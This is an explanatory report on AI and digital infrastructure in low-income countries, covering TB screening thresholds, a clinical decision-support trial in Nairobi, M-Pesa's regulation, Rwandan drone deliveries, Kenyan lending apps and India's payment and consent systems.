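In June 2025 WHO approved six TB detection software products that had met its performance standards in an independent evaluation, according to the statement reproduced in EATG's *WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided detection of TB* (2025). A ministry with nobody to test such software can now choose from that list. WHO still does not recommend the software for children under 15, and it reminds programmes that anyone who screens positive needs a confirmatory test before treatment.

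When the software flags a healthy person, the confirmatory test usually corrects the mistake. But when the software gives a low score to someone with tuberculosis, no sample reaches the laboratory, and the mistake is discovered only when that person gets sicker and seeks care. By then they may have infected others. The score threshold for sending a sample determines how often the software misses people with tuberculosis.

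### Setting the threshold in Manila

*Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding* (Carnimeo, Phillips and colleagues, 2026) describes how the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières set a threshold for TB detection software in Tondo, a very crowded and poor district of Manila. The team screened people from a truck with an X-ray machine. Before the software arrived, radiologists had sent 224 of 641 people, or 35 percent, for a laboratory test. The team ran those 641 X-rays through the software and ranked the scores. The 224th highest was about 27, so a threshold of 27 would have sent the same number of people to the laboratory. The team started slightly lower, at 25, to miss fewer cases.

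The truck screened up to 87 people a day, and the laboratory could take 30 samples a day from people the software flagged. To stay within the laboratory's capacity, the software had to flag no more than about 35 percent of the people screened. In the first two weeks it flagged 37.5 percent. The team raised the threshold for flagging to 28, and the share settled at 32 to 34 percent. Delays mattered because many people in Tondo move around for work at the port, and a patient may have left by the time a late result arrives.

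Eight months later the team reviewed the results from the lowest-scoring samples and found that few contained tuberculosis, so it raised the threshold again, to 32. On the data collected up to then, this would have saved 402 laboratory tests and missed seven of 340 confirmed cases, or about one missed case for every 57 tests saved. The team considered the manufacturer's recommended threshold of 60 unacceptable because, although it would have saved 1,579 tests, it would have missed 88 cases, more than a quarter of the total.

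These figures somewhat understate the missed cases. People who scored below the threshold and had no symptoms gave no sample, so nobody knows how many of them had tuberculosis. As further safeguards, the programme took samples from anyone with symptoms such as a long cough or night sweats, whatever their score, and let radiologists overrule the software and send someone for testing.

The charity still needed skilled people after the software took over the radiologist's routine reading. Two staff members trained at the manufacturer's headquarters in the Netherlands and then spent three weeks teaching the team in Manila. Somebody had to rank the scores, track the results and negotiate with the city's laboratories. The charity also bought two more testing machines and hired a technician for each. In Carnimeo's *Implementing computer-aided detection for TB active case finding* (2026), staff said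 that the change in their roles was hard at first and that they needed technical support. But the software did save scarce expertise overall, because one epidemiologist can calibrate it for a whole city, whereas a radiologist reads one X-ray at a time.

### 10,000 people and one laboratory

A threshold that suits Manila may not suit another place, because the number of tests depends on how common the disease is as well as on the software. If a programme screens *N* people and a share *d* of them have tuberculosis, the laboratory receives

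tests = *N* × [*d* × sensitivity + (1 − *d*) × (1 − specificity)]

Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the software flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the software clears. Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity and reduces specificity.

In *Clinical evaluation of computer-aided digital x-ray detection of pulmonary tuberculosis*, Scott, Perumal and colleagues (2025) measured both sensitivity and specificity in South African communities, using the same version of the software as the Manila team. At a threshold of 5, these were 90.4 percent and 44.9 percent respectively. If 100 of 10,000 people have tuberculosis, the software flags about 90 of them, along with 5,455 of the 9,900 who don't have it. The laboratory must then run 5,545 tests, more than 98 percent of them on people without the disease.

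The table gives their estimates for three thresholds and for testing everyone without the software. The last column adds the time a laboratory would need if it could run 30 tests a day, as the one in Manila could at the start.

| Threshold | People with tuberculosis sent for testing | Laboratory tests | Cases confirmed | Days of laboratory work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (test everyone) | 100 | 10,000 | 65 | 333 |
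| 5 | 90 | 5,545 | 59 | 185 |
| 24 | 76 | 2,987 | 50 | 100 |
| 50 | 62 | 1,082 | 40 | 36 |

A truck that screens 87 people a day would need 115 days to see all 10,000. At a threshold of 24, the laboratory can keep up with the truck. At a threshold of 5, the truck sends 48 samples a day to a laboratory that can test 30, and the backlog grows until some patients have moved away before their samples are tested. The lower threshold finds nine more cases in theory, but it may find fewer in practice unless the programme pays for more laboratory capacity. It also increases the number of people wrongly diagnosed with tuberculosis from 58 to 109, because the laboratory test is occasionally wrong.

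Scott and colleagues estimate that each case found and treated costs $3,745 at a threshold of 5 and $2,207 at a threshold of 50. A manager who judges the programme by cost per case would choose 50, the threshold that misses the most people. The estimate leaves out the cost of the infections those people pass on, which makes that threshold look better than it is.

Lowering the threshold from 24 to 5 requires 284 extra tests for each extra case found, about five times as many tests per case as in the Manila team's trade-off. Tuberculosis was several times more common among the people screened in Tondo than the 1 percent assumed here, which probably explains much of the difference. The manufacturer's own threshold is also uncertain, because Scott and colleagues give it as 50 and the Manila researchers as 60 for the same version. New versions may score the same X-ray differently, so a programme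 has to repeat the calibration after an update.

The threshold may also need to differ between patients. Scott and colleagues found the software less accurate for people with HIV, people who had previously had tuberculosis, and people over 55. It gave a person with tuberculosis a higher score than a person without it about 85 percent of the time among people without HIV, but 76 percent of the time among people with HIV. Their case-control design, which picks patients with and without the disease separately, can bias estimates of accuracy, but the gap matters because people with HIV are more likely to die of tuberculosis.

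A large programme in Delhi shows how much laboratory work even a selective threshold creates. The Pioneer's *AI chest x-ray screening flags 18,000, confirms 877 TB cases* (2026) reports that between July 2025 and March 2026 health workers X-rayed 168,568 people in the city's slums. Software from the Indian company Qure.ai flagged 18,377 of them. Laboratories tested 16,866 of those flagged and confirmed 877 cases. The other 1,511 never completed a test. If tuberculosis was as common among them as among those tested, about 79 of them had the disease and went undiagnosed.

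### Thailand's eye clinics

The best-known early failure of medical AI in a setting like this had more to do with conditions in the clinics than with the software's accuracy. In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (2020), Beede and colleagues at Google studied how 11 clinics in Thailand used a system that checks for eye damage from diabetes. Nurses often took the photographs in rooms that weren't dark enough, and the system rejected about a fifth of the images as too poor to grade. Slow internet connections delayed uploads and held up the queue. Patients whose images were rejected had to see a specialist elsewhere, which could mean missing a day's work, even when the nurse could see nothing wrong.

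Later results were better. Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues, in *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning in a multisite national screening programme* (2022), tested the system on 7,651 patients at nine Thai primary-care sites. It detected 91 percent of sight-threatening cases, while the specialists who reviewed the images detected 85 percent. In 2024 Google announced that partners in Thailand and India planned to provide six million screenings over ten years. The early problems are therefore weak evidence against using such software today, but they are still a good reason to test lighting, connections and referral routes before launch.

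### Advice to clinicians in Nairobi

Software can also advise a person and leave the decision to them. Penda Health runs 16 primary-care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients there see a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma in medicine rather than a doctor's degree. Each time the officer finishes part of a patient's record, Penda's AI Consult tool sends the officer's notes, without the patient's name, to OpenAI's GPT-4o model. The tool shows green if it finds no problem, yellow for a moderate concern and red for a serious one. Officers can ignore a yellow signal. They must open and acknowledge a red one before they continue, but they don't have to follow its advice.

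The designers had to ration the officers' attention, much as the X-ray threshold rations laboratory tests. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) report in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* that an earlier version worked only when officers clicked a button, which they did in about 60 percent of visits. The new version checked every visit, but in testing it showed red too often, for instance when a patient's history was incomplete. Officers who see too many alerts start to ignore them all, so Penda raised the threshold for a red alert.

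In the 2025 study, Penda gave the tool to about half of its clinicians and compared 39,849 visits with and without it. Independent doctors rated a selection of the records and found that clinicians with the tool made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors. That means avoiding one diagnostic error about every 18 visits and one treatment error about every 14. In the group with the tool, 3.8 percent of patients later said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3 percent in the other group, but a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

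Penda and OpenAI employees wrote nearly all of the study, and both organisations had an interest in a good result. The raters judged written records, so a tool that prompts clinicians to write fuller notes could improve the ratings more than the care. The effect grew after Penda began encouraging clinicians to use the tool, so a clinic that only installs it may see a smaller effect.

One result is evidence against the worry that skills fade. Among clinicians who had the tool, the share of visits in which its first response was red fell from 45 to 35 percent over the study. They seem to have learned to avoid the mistakes that triggered alerts, although some may only have learned what to write down to keep the tool from flagging them. Nobody tested how they performed after losing the tool, which would measure skill better.

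Agweyu and colleagues ran a stricter test of the tool at the same clinics between April and July 2025. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without it and enrolled 9,691 patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included unresolved symptoms that brought the patient back, an unplanned transfer to a hospital, and harm such as a missed diagnosis. Treatment failed in 2.2 percent of patients whose officers had the tool and 2.0 percent of the others.

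After adjusting for differences between clinics and officers, Agweyu and colleagues estimated that the odds of failure were 23 percent lower with the tool. Before the adjustment, failure was more common with the tool, probably because the two groups' patients were distributed differently across clinics. One clinic supplied 1,088 patients to the group with the tool and 401 to the group without it, while another supplied 90 and 585. The adjusted estimate is better, but it is too uncertain to establish a benefit because the data are consistent with anything from a 45 percent reduction in the odds to an 8 percent increase.

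Doctors who reviewed 2,000 records found appropriate diagnoses and treatment plans more often in the group that had the tool. It cost about four cents per patient, and spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents. But the researchers found no clear difference in whether officers prescribed antibiotics correctly, or in how they treated high blood pressure or malnutrition.

### Why better decisions may not show up in outcomes

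About 98 percent of patients in each group avoided treatment failure. Many illnesses in primary care clear up even when misdiagnosed, so avoiding an error often makes no difference within two weeks. Other benefits come much later, such as when treatment for high blood pressure prevents a stroke ten years on. Patients may also fail to buy or take the right medicine.

The trial was also too small to detect a modest effect. Agweyu and colleagues planned it to detect a fall in treatment failure from 2 percent to 1 percent. If treatment errors caused every failure, surely an overestimate, and the tool prevented 13 percent of those errors, failures would fall from 2.0 to 1.74 percent. Detecting that difference would take well over 100,000 patients, according to the standard formula with the trial's own allowance for patients sharing a clinician. The trial is decent evidence against a large short-term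 benefit but provides little evidence about a small one.

Officers often didn't follow the tool's advice. The researchers had experts review 1,000 red alerts. The experts judged 92 percent of the tool's responses to be mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, but the officers followed the advice fully in only 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The experts considered 716 of the officers' 1,000 decisions unjustified. Even if those included all 195 decisions that fully followed the advice, the experts must have considered at least 521 of the other 805 unjustified.

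The experts' judgments do not show that the software should have acted on its own. The officer had a patient in the room and less time than the experts to study the record, and patients may have refused a test or been unable to pay for one. The experts also judged 42 of the 1,000 responses at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Penda sees more than 1,000 patients a day. If about a third of visits produced a red alert, as at the end of the 2025 study, a tool acting alone might give about 15 patients a day bad treatment.

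The trial can't show which arrangement would do less harm, because a clinical officer made every decision in both groups. To compare the arrangements, researchers would have to let the software act without approval in some narrow class of cases, and they would need a reliable way to stop it.

The trial also had far more supervision than an ordinary clinic. Research staff phoned patients 3 and 14 days after each visit, six family doctors judged the outcomes, and an independent board could have recommended stopping the trial. Kenya's medical device regulator had decided that the tool was outside its remit. In everyday use, Penda's own quality team does most of the checking. It audits records regularly and had years of experience with simpler software. Many public clinics that could buy the same model have no such team.

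## Leapfrogging: when skipping a stage has worked, and what it required

If a clinic needs years of practice at auditing records before it can use AI safely, AI loses much of its appeal for countries that want fast progress. Optimists answer that poor countries have skipped stages before. Millions of Africans bought a mobile phone without ever having had a landline. Economists call it leapfrogging when a country adopts a newer technology without first building the one it replaced elsewhere.

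### Why arriving late can help

A latecomer has no old system to protect or write off. The economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron, in *Economic Backwardness in Historical Perspective* (1962), argued that nineteenth-century latecomers such as Germany and Russia could install the newest machinery straight away. Many peasants there wanted work, but disciplined factory workers were scarce, so labour-saving machines could be profitable despite low wages. Latecomers also found substitutes for what they lacked. British firms had largely financed themselves, while banks supplied the capital in Germany and the state supplied it in Russia.

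Brezis, Krugman and Tsiddon (1993), in *Leapfrogging in International Competition*, explain why a leading country may pass up a better technology. In their model, a rich and a poor country have equal numbers of workers, and workers get better at a technology by using it. A new method arrives that will eventually beat the old one, but beginners produce less with it than the rich country's experienced workers produce with the old one. Firms in the rich country therefore don't switch. The poor country adopts the new method if it can then undercut them:

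*w*(poor) / *A*(new) < *w*(rich) / *A*(old)

Here *w* is the wage and *A* is output per worker. At the start, the rich country makes all the manufactured goods and the poor country grows all the food, so wages depend on how the world divides its spending between the two. If 60 percent goes to manufactures, wages in the rich country are 1.5 times (60/40) those in the poor country. The new method is then profitable in the poor country once beginners using it produce more than two-thirds as much as the rich country's experienced workers. The rich country has no reason to switch until beginners can match those workers. By then the poor country has been gaining experience with the new method, and it may overtake the rich country.

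In the model, experience with the old technology helps little with the new one. This is doubtful for AI, because an agency that has kept digital records for 20 years has data to test a classifier on. Low wages can also make AI less attractive. A program that costs $20,000 a year and does the work of two clerks pays for itself if each clerk earns $15,000, but not if each earns $3,000. In a poor country, the case is stronger for software that does work nobody can be hired to do, much as Gerschenkron argued about factory workers.

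### What a latecomer still needs

In *ICTs and the possibilities for leapfrogging by developing countries*, Steinmueller (2001) sets four conditions for leapfrogging with information technology. The country needs people and organisations able to learn and adapt the technology, which he calls absorptive capacity. It needs access to equipment and know-how, which patents or a dominant supplier can block. It needs complementary capabilities, such as software skills and equipment that works on an unsteady power supply. It also needs links to users through distribution, marketing and support.

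Some older skills become unnecessary. Engineers who lay out circuit boards with software never have to learn to draft them by hand. But Steinmueller considered absorptive capacity an "irreducible" requirement in every case. He also thought that the difficulties of using information technology, as opposed to making it, were nearly all organisational. Managers have to hand over responsibility to the staff who use the new tools, and many don't want to.

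One of Steinmueller's examples suggests that a country can also skip a safeguard. In 2001 Malaysia planned to issue two million smart cards that would link citizens to government services. He cites researchers who thought rich countries would find it very difficult to put a passport, driving licence and health information on one card, because people there worried about confidentiality and government control. Weaker resistance may have let Malaysia move faster, but it did not make the card safer.

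History also suggests that a country can get a technology early and still not use it much. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2018) found that poor countries have been catching up in how soon they adopt technologies but falling behind in how intensively they use them. A 2014 presentation of the work put the average delay between a technology's invention and its arrival in a country at 119 years for mechanised spindles, 39 for cars, 13 for mobile phones and seven for the internet.

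Comin and Mestieri estimated how heavily each country would use a technology in the long run, after allowing for its income. The average country would use ships with engines 99 percent as intensively as Western countries do, but mobile phones only 47 percent and the internet 38 percent. The sample of countries differs between technologies, so these figures are only roughly comparable. They suspect that know-how explains the gap. People learn to use a technology productively by using it, so countries that use it little gain little of that know-how. ChatGPT's quick spread to middle-income countries therefore shows how soon AI arrived there, but not whether a ministry can get much out of it.

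### M-Pesa: a letter years before the law

M-Pesa, a Kenyan service for sending money by mobile phone, is the standard example of successful leapfrogging. A customer gives cash to an agent, often a shopkeeper, who credits the customer's phone account. The customer can then send the credit to someone else's phone, and the recipient exchanges it for cash at another agent. In 2006, the year before the phone company Safaricom launched M-Pesa, only 19 percent of Kenyans had a bank account.

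The Alliance for Financial Inclusion's *Enabling mobile money transfer* (2010) describes how the central bank handled M-Pesa. After Safaricom approached the bank in August 2006, the bank's supervisors, lawyers, payment specialists and researchers asked whether M-Pesa was legally a bank, whether criminals could launder money through it, and whether the technology would work. In January 2007 the lawyers concluded that M-Pesa was not a bank. Customers' money would sit in a trust account at a commercial bank, Safaricom could not lend or spend it, and customers would earn no interest.

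The central bank had no clear authority over payment companies that weren't banks, and its draft payments law was a low priority for parliament. The bank was willing to simply let M-Pesa start, but Safaricom wanted more certainty, so in February 2007 the bank issued a short letter of no objection. The letter allowed the launch on condition that M-Pesa protected customers against fraud and loss, guarded against money laundering, kept records for regulators and obeyed existing laws on its dealings with agents and customers. The arrangement resembled later regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised trials under temporary rules.

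The bank kept monitoring the service after the launch. Safaricom sent it monthly returns and asked for approval before adding services such as salary payments. Customers could send no more than 35,000 shillings, about $450, in one transaction. The bank could also easily check for missing money, because the trust account's balance had to equal the total credit on customers' phones.

Consult Hyperion, the consultancy that tested the system's security, had also developed the software, so this check was less independent than it should have been. The Alliance for Financial Inclusion wrote its case study in close collaboration with the central bank, so the study probably presents the bank's decisions favorably.

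By December 2008 M-Pesa had more than four million customers, commercial banks were complaining of unfair competition, and the finance minister had publicly called for an audit. The central bank could point to its legal opinion, the monthly returns and a survey in which more than 80 percent of 3,000 users said they were happy with the service. It also started asking Safaricom for complaint data and commissioned an analysis of how long customers left money in their accounts. A failure would have hurt many people but hardly threatened the financial system, because M-Pesa moved less than 1 percent as much money in 2008 as the system for large bank transfers.

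Kenya's parliament passed a payments act in 2011, but it took effect only in March 2014 (Kenya Law, *National Payment System Act*, 2011). Detailed regulations followed that August. According to GSMA's *Kenya's new regulatory framework for e-money issuers*, Kenya had 26.2 million registered mobile-money accounts by then, and the rules for providers had until then been set out in letters of no objection. BFA Global (2021) explains that the regulations required companies to spread customers' money over several trust accounts or put it in government securities. This limits the damage if one bank fails.

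Kenya's rules are still changing. *Kenya National Payment System Bill, 2026 proposes comprehensive overhaul* (2026) reports that a draft bill would replace the whole act. According to allAfrica's *Bill Proposes Sh250mn Minimum Capital for E-Money Issuers* (2026), the bill would require mobile-money companies to have at least 250 million shillings (about $1.9 million) in capital and to use systems that work with their competitors' systems.

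Kenya shows that a regulator can start without a dedicated law, though its central bank already had the lawyers and supervisors to question Safaricom. M-Pesa spared the country from building thousands of bank branches, but it still needed a huge network of agents to handle cash.

### Did M-Pesa reduce poverty?

Njuguna Ndung'u, a former governor of Kenya's central bank, reports that the share of Kenyans with access to formal financial services rose from 26.7 percent in 2006 to over 75 percent in 2016. It is harder to establish whether this reduced poverty.

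*The long-run poverty and gender impacts of mobile money* (Suri and Jack, 2016) provides the best-known estimate, that M-Pesa had lifted at least 194,000 households, or 2 percent of all Kenyan households, out of extreme poverty. Because users tended to be richer than non-users to begin with, Suri and Jack didn't simply compare the two groups. They counted how many new M-Pesa agents opened within a kilometre of each household between 2008 and 2010, and compared households' consumption in 2014. This method assumes that agents spread without regard to which neighbourhoods were about to prosper, and several tests suggested that they did.

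Each additional mobile-money agent was associated with about 1.2 percent more consumption per person. In households headed by women, the figure was about 3.1 percent, so those that gained six agents consumed about 18.5 percent more than those that gained none. Suri and Jack also estimated that 185,000 women moved into business or retail as their main occupation.

In *A close look at the long-term impacts of mobile money study*, Gubbins considers Suri and Jack's study strong but warns against reading too much into it. The study measures how close households were to M-Pesa agents, not whether anyone in the household used M-Pesa. Suri and Jack left out Kenya's far north and dropped Nairobi after losing touch with many households there. Elsewhere they lost 35 percent of the sample over six years. The growth in agents was also correlated with earlier use of bank accounts, so the spread of agents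 may not have been quite random.

A stricter comparison weakens the headline figure. Suri and Jack found no clear overall effect on the change in each household's consumption between 2008 and 2014. Consumption rose with the number of agents in households headed by women and, if anything, fell slightly in those headed by men. Gubbins suggests that M-Pesa may have led better-off households headed by men to send more money to relatives in households headed by women. That could still reduce poverty, but without raising total income.

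Bateman, Duvendack and Loubere (2019) are much harsher in *Is fin-tech the new panacea for poverty alleviation and local development?* They object that many small businesses fail, citing a survey in which about 46 percent of Kenya's small firms closed within a year. They also argue that new traders take customers from existing ones and that Suri and Jack ignored rising debt.

The objection about failed businesses is weaker than it sounds, because Suri and Jack measured household consumption in 2014, after many of those businesses would have failed. The objection about lost customers is stronger, because if new traders took business from people in places with fewer agents, the comparison would overstate M-Pesa's benefits. Debt is also a fair concern, since a household can borrow to consume more for a while. M-Pesa probably did help many households headed by women, but the figure of 194,000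 is much less certain than its frequent repetition suggests.

### Blood by drone in Rwanda

Rwanda's medical drones are closer to autonomous AI because they fly themselves. Zipline, an American company, began delivering blood to Rwandan hospitals in October 2016. A health worker orders blood by phone or message, and staff at Zipline's base pack it and launch the drone. The drone follows a planned route, drops the box by parachute and returns. Staff at the base are on the loop, meaning they watch the flights and can intervene but don't steer.

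Rwanda introduced drone regulations in 2016 and moved to performance-based rules in 2018. Ordinary aviation rules often prescribe the equipment an aircraft must have or require a pilot to keep it in sight. Under performance-based rules, the government sets the level of safety a mission must reach, and the operator has to show how it will reach that level. A flight over farmland can therefore face lighter requirements than one over a city. The approach lets a regulator approve aircraft that nobody had in mind when the rules were written, but someone at the aviation authority has to judge whether the operator's evidence is good enough. This makes it a poor fit for a country short of specialists unless there are few operators to assess, as in Rwanda, which began with one main operator and one main use.

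Zipline also supplied much of the operational capacity itself. It hired and trained Rwandans to prepare, launch and monitor the aircraft, and the government bought a delivery service instead of a fleet it would have had to maintain. Hospital staff only needed to know how to order and collect blood. This arrangement is a substitute in Gerschenkron's sense, although it leaves the country dependent on the company.

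*Effect of unmanned aerial vehicle (drone) delivery on blood product delivery time and wastage in Rwanda* (Nisingizwe et al., 2022) covers 12,733 orders delivered to 20 health facilities between 2017 and 2019. The average drone delivery took about 50 minutes, which was 79 minutes faster than the estimated driving time and 98 minutes faster than an estimate based on emergency road transport. About seven fewer blood units expired unused each month, a reduction of 67 percent after a year, probably because hospitals that can get blood within an hour don't need to stockpile it.

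The time savings depend on estimates of how long the same trips would have taken by road, and other improvements in the hospitals may explain part of the fall in waste. The study did not measure whether fewer patients died. Still, such a large fall in waste would be hard to explain if the drones had been unreliable.

### Lending apps without a licence

Kenya's digital lenders also leapfrogged, with worse results. In 2012 Safaricom and the Commercial Bank of Africa, a licensed bank, launched M-Shwari, which offers savings accounts and small loans through M-Pesa. Within a few years, companies without a banking licence were offering loans through phone apps. Many of these apps read the applicant's payment messages, contacts and other phone data, calculated a credit score and sent the money within minutes. No person approved the individual loans, so these lenders were early deployers of autonomous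 AI, though some of their scoring models were probably simple.

The central bank supervised lenders that took deposits, but the app companies lent their investors' money, so they fell into a legal gap much like M-Pesa's. Safaricom, however, was a large company with a reputation to protect, and it had asked for the central bank's approval. A small lender could put an app in an online store without asking anyone. According to the Alliance for Financial Inclusion, central bank officials had already wondered in 2008 what would happen if later applicants lacked Safaricom's standing.

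Digital lending did considerable harm. In the survey for *A Digital Credit Revolution* (Kaffenberger, Totolo and Soursourian, 2018), about half of Kenya's digital borrowers said they had repaid a loan late, and roughly one in eight had defaulted. Some lenders' debt collectors phoned borrowers' relatives and employers, using numbers the app had copied from the borrower's phone. Lenders also reported people to credit bureaus over debts of a few dollars, which could keep them from getting other loans. Bateman and colleagues add that young people borrowed to gamble, since they could take out the loan and place the bet on the same phone.

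Digital credit helped some people. Suri, Bharadwaj and Jack (2021), in *Fintech and Household Resilience to Shocks*, compared people just above and just below the credit score needed for an M-Shwari loan. Households that qualified were about six percentage points less likely to cut spending on things like medicine or school after a setback. This is good evidence that small instant loans can be useful, but the study covered a product backed by a licensed bank, not the apps with the worst reputations.

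In April 2020 the central bank stopped unregulated lenders from reporting defaulters to credit bureaus. Parliament gave it the power to license digital lenders in December 2021, and regulations followed in March 2022 that banned threats and calls to a borrower's contacts, among other things. By September 2022, 288 lenders had applied and the central bank had licensed ten. Writing the rules took about three months once the bank had the power, but examining the lenders took far longer, and in the meantime borrowers had little way to tell a sound applicant from a bad one.

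### How autonomous AI compares

The table sets these cases beside a plausible use of autonomous AI, software that decides claims for a welfare benefit.

| | M-Pesa | Rwanda's drones | Kenya's lending apps | AI that decides benefit claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the country imports | Software | Aircraft and software | Often software and capital | Usually the model |
| What must be local | Agents and a trust account | Flight staff and air traffic control | Repayment data and debt collection | Registers, test data, reviewers and appeals |
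| How failure shows | Missing money | Late blood or a crash | Harassment is visible, wrongful refusals mostly aren't | People may not know a decision was wrong |
| What one regulator can see | One company's accounts | One main operator's flights | Very little before 2022 | Often only part of the system |

Access to equipment is fairly easy with AI, since Penda Health could rent the model behind its tool. But OpenAI kept control of that model, whereas Kenya's trust account stayed in Kenya whatever happened to Safaricom's foreign suppliers. If a vendor changes its model, a ministry's tests may no longer apply, and if the vendor leaves the market, the ministry may have no system at all.

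Deploying AI takes more local knowledge than it appears to, and that knowledge is harder to buy as a service than drone delivery. Zipline could train its own crews because flying a drone safely takes much the same skills in Rwanda as in California. A vendor can't as easily supply knowledge of which civil registers are out of date or which applicants have two spellings of their name. Even the ready-made tuberculosis software in Manila needed a local threshold.

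Visibility seems to me the condition on which AI most often fails.

M-Pesa customers knew at once if their money vanished, and hospitals knew if their blood never came. But a person whom software wrongly refuses a benefit may assume that the refusal was correct. The lending apps had both visible and hidden failures. Kenyans heard about the abusive phone calls because borrowers complained, but hardly anyone knew how many creditworthy people the apps had turned down.

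Oversight of AI is also more scattered than it was for M-Pesa. Kenya's communications regulator left M-Pesa's financial side to the central bank, which could monitor the whole service through one company's regulatory filings. An AI benefits system might involve a welfare ministry, a civil registry, a bank, a local contractor and a foreign developer, each answering to a different authority or to none.

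These comparisons give reason not to assume that AI in general will follow M-Pesa's path, but some uses come close. For example, software that reads X-rays in one national tuberculosis programme has a single deployer, and a laboratory checks part of its work. A government that wants to repeat Kenya's success would do better to start with a use like this than with software that settles benefit claims across several agencies.

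### Can countries leapfrog with AI, or with its governance?

When it announced its report on AI, the World Bank (2026) said that AI could let developing countries do in a decade what might otherwise take a century. It said governments must first quickly close gaps in electricity, connectivity, skills and institutions, conditions much like Steinmueller's. Its chief economist, Indermit Gill, argued that these countries need small, cheap tools adapted to local conditions, not large models or big data centres. The bank advises them to adopt existing tools, then adapt them, and only later try to work at the frontier.

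The World Bank's own president, Ajay Banga, had been less sure in October 2025 that developing countries could leapfrog into AI as Africa had with mobile money. When asked, he answered, "I'm not certain that is completely clear to me," according to Shareef in *Everyone is betting on leapfrogging AI*. His reason was that "big AI" needs a lot of computing power and electricity.

Banga and Gill disagree less than it seems, since one was talking about big AI and the other about small tools. A country can use AI without building it, just as Kenya used mobile phones without making them. Grigorian (2026) similarly argues in *Developing Countries Can't Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race* that indebted governments have little money for AI industrial policy but can still help businesses adopt AI.

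Even small tools have infrastructure requirements, and nearly a third of rural schools in sub-Saharan Africa lack reliable electricity, while more than two-thirds lack dependable internet access. The World Bank also finds that the share of notable new models that developers release openly has fallen since 2020. This could make adaptation harder, although the number of good open models may still be growing. The evidence falls well short of supporting the promise of a century's progress in a decade. By the bank's count, only 0.2 percent of articles on AI in health care measure its effect on patients' health or on the quality or efficiency of care.

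Shareef, a former technology minister of state in the Maldives, thinks governments are wrong to try to leapfrog in chips and models, where they can't catch up. He argues that they can leapfrog in governance because they have no outdated identity systems to retire and no domestic AI industry to protect. His example is Rwanda, which launched a state-owned payment switch in early 2025. The switch runs on open-source software and was designed from the start to connect different providers. India's payment system is a much larger example of building rules into shared infrastructure.

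Safeguards are cheaper to include in a new system than to add to an old one. M-Pesa's trust account, in place from the first day, did more for customers than a long rulebook would have done. But latecomers can still have powerful companies to appease. Nigeria has no domestic rival to Meta, which made Meta's threat to leave more serious.

Steinmueller's point about absorptive capacity also applies to regulators. A government can build record-keeping into a new benefits system, but it still needs people to read the records. Even Rwanda, which has succeeded with drones and payments, has not yet opened its AI office.

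## India's digital public infrastructure: rules built into shared systems

India has written some of its rules into the software of its digital public infrastructure (DPI), the systems for identity, payments and data exchange that banks, lenders and ministries share. A payment or data request that breaks one of these rules fails. This approach is attractive to a country with few inspectors because they don't have to catch breaches that the software prevents, but it works only for rules that a computer can check.

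### Identity, payments and data

Aadhaar, the identity system, gives each resident a 12-digit number and stores their fingerprints, iris scans and photograph. To verify a customer's identity, a bank sends the number with a new fingerprint scan or a one-time code, and the central database returns "yes" or "no". If the customer agrees, the database can also send their name and address, so the bank can open an account without paper documents. Fingerprint matching is never certain, and someone can lose a food ration if the database wrongly returns "no".

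The Unified Payments Interface (UPI) moves money between bank accounts within seconds. The National Payments Corporation of India (NPCI) runs it. NPCI is a non-profit company set up by the banks' association and the central bank, the Reserve Bank of India (RBI), and it calls itself the umbrella body for the country's retail payment systems (NPCI, 2026). About 555 million people had joined UPI by June 2026, according to News On AIR's *Nearly 55.5 Crore Users Onboarded on UPI as of June* (2026). UPI handled 24.5 billion payments that August, or nearly 800 million a day, according to Seth (2026) in *When AI takes over the daily UPI payments*.

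The third part is the Data Empowerment and Protection Architecture (DEPA), a design that a government policy institute published in 2020. Under DEPA, one institution passes a customer's data to another only after the customer consents in a standard, machine-readable form. DEPA is most developed in finance, where RBI licenses companies called account aggregators to carry the consent requests and the data. Aggregators are not allowed to lend money or read what they carry.

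A tailor who wants to borrow ₹20,000 (about $210) for a sewing machine might use all three systems. The lender confirms her identity through Aadhaar, fetches six months of bank statements through an aggregator, and uses UPI to pay out the loan and collect the instalments. Software can do all this in minutes without a person reviewing the application, much as Kenya's lending apps did. The lender can score her without copying her phone contacts, although these systems don't stop an app from asking for them too.

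### One payment

Suppose the tailor buys thread for ₹300. She scans the shop's code, and her payment app fills in the shop's UPI address. When she first installed the app, it linked her account to her phone and SIM card, so a request from another phone fails. She then types a PIN into a screen that NPCI's software controls. The software encrypts the PIN, and the app never receives the unencrypted PIN.

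The phone and the PIN are two separate proofs of identity. RBI's *Authentication mechanisms for digital payment transactions* directions (2025) require at least two for almost every domestic digital payment. Unless the customer uses a physical card at a till, one of them must be unique to that payment, so that a thief cannot record and reuse it.

The app's partner bank sends the request to NPCI's central switch. The switch accepts messages only from banks and apps that NPCI has admitted, and it rejects any amount above the cap. It identifies the shop's bank and sends a debit request to the tailor's bank, which checks the PIN, the phone, the balance and her daily limit, then takes ₹300 from her account. The switch then sends the shop's bank a request to credit the shop. Each bank logs the payment under the same reference number, so if the shop says it never received the money, both sides can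 look up the same record.

The tailor approves her loan instalments once, as a standing mandate. Unlike a single payment, this mandate can expire or be revoked. RBI's *Digital Payments – E-mandate Framework* (2026) requires every mandate to have an end date and lets her withdraw it at any time. Once she has approved the mandate, her bank may pay up to ₹15,000 (about $158) per instalment without asking her to authenticate again. For insurance premiums, mutual funds and credit card bills, the limit is ₹100,000. The bank must also notify her at least 24 hours before each debit so that she can refuse it. Software can enforce the end date and the cap and send the notice, but it can't ensure that she reads it.

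### One consent request

Before any of this, the lender had to see the tailor's bank statements. It sent the aggregator a request in a fixed format, stating what kind of data it wanted, the period the data should cover, the purpose, how often it would fetch the data, how long it would keep it and how long the permission would last. Only institutions under a financial regulator may send such a request. The tailor opened the aggregator's app, chose which accounts to share and approved the request. The aggregator then signed a digital record of her permission, called a consent artefact.

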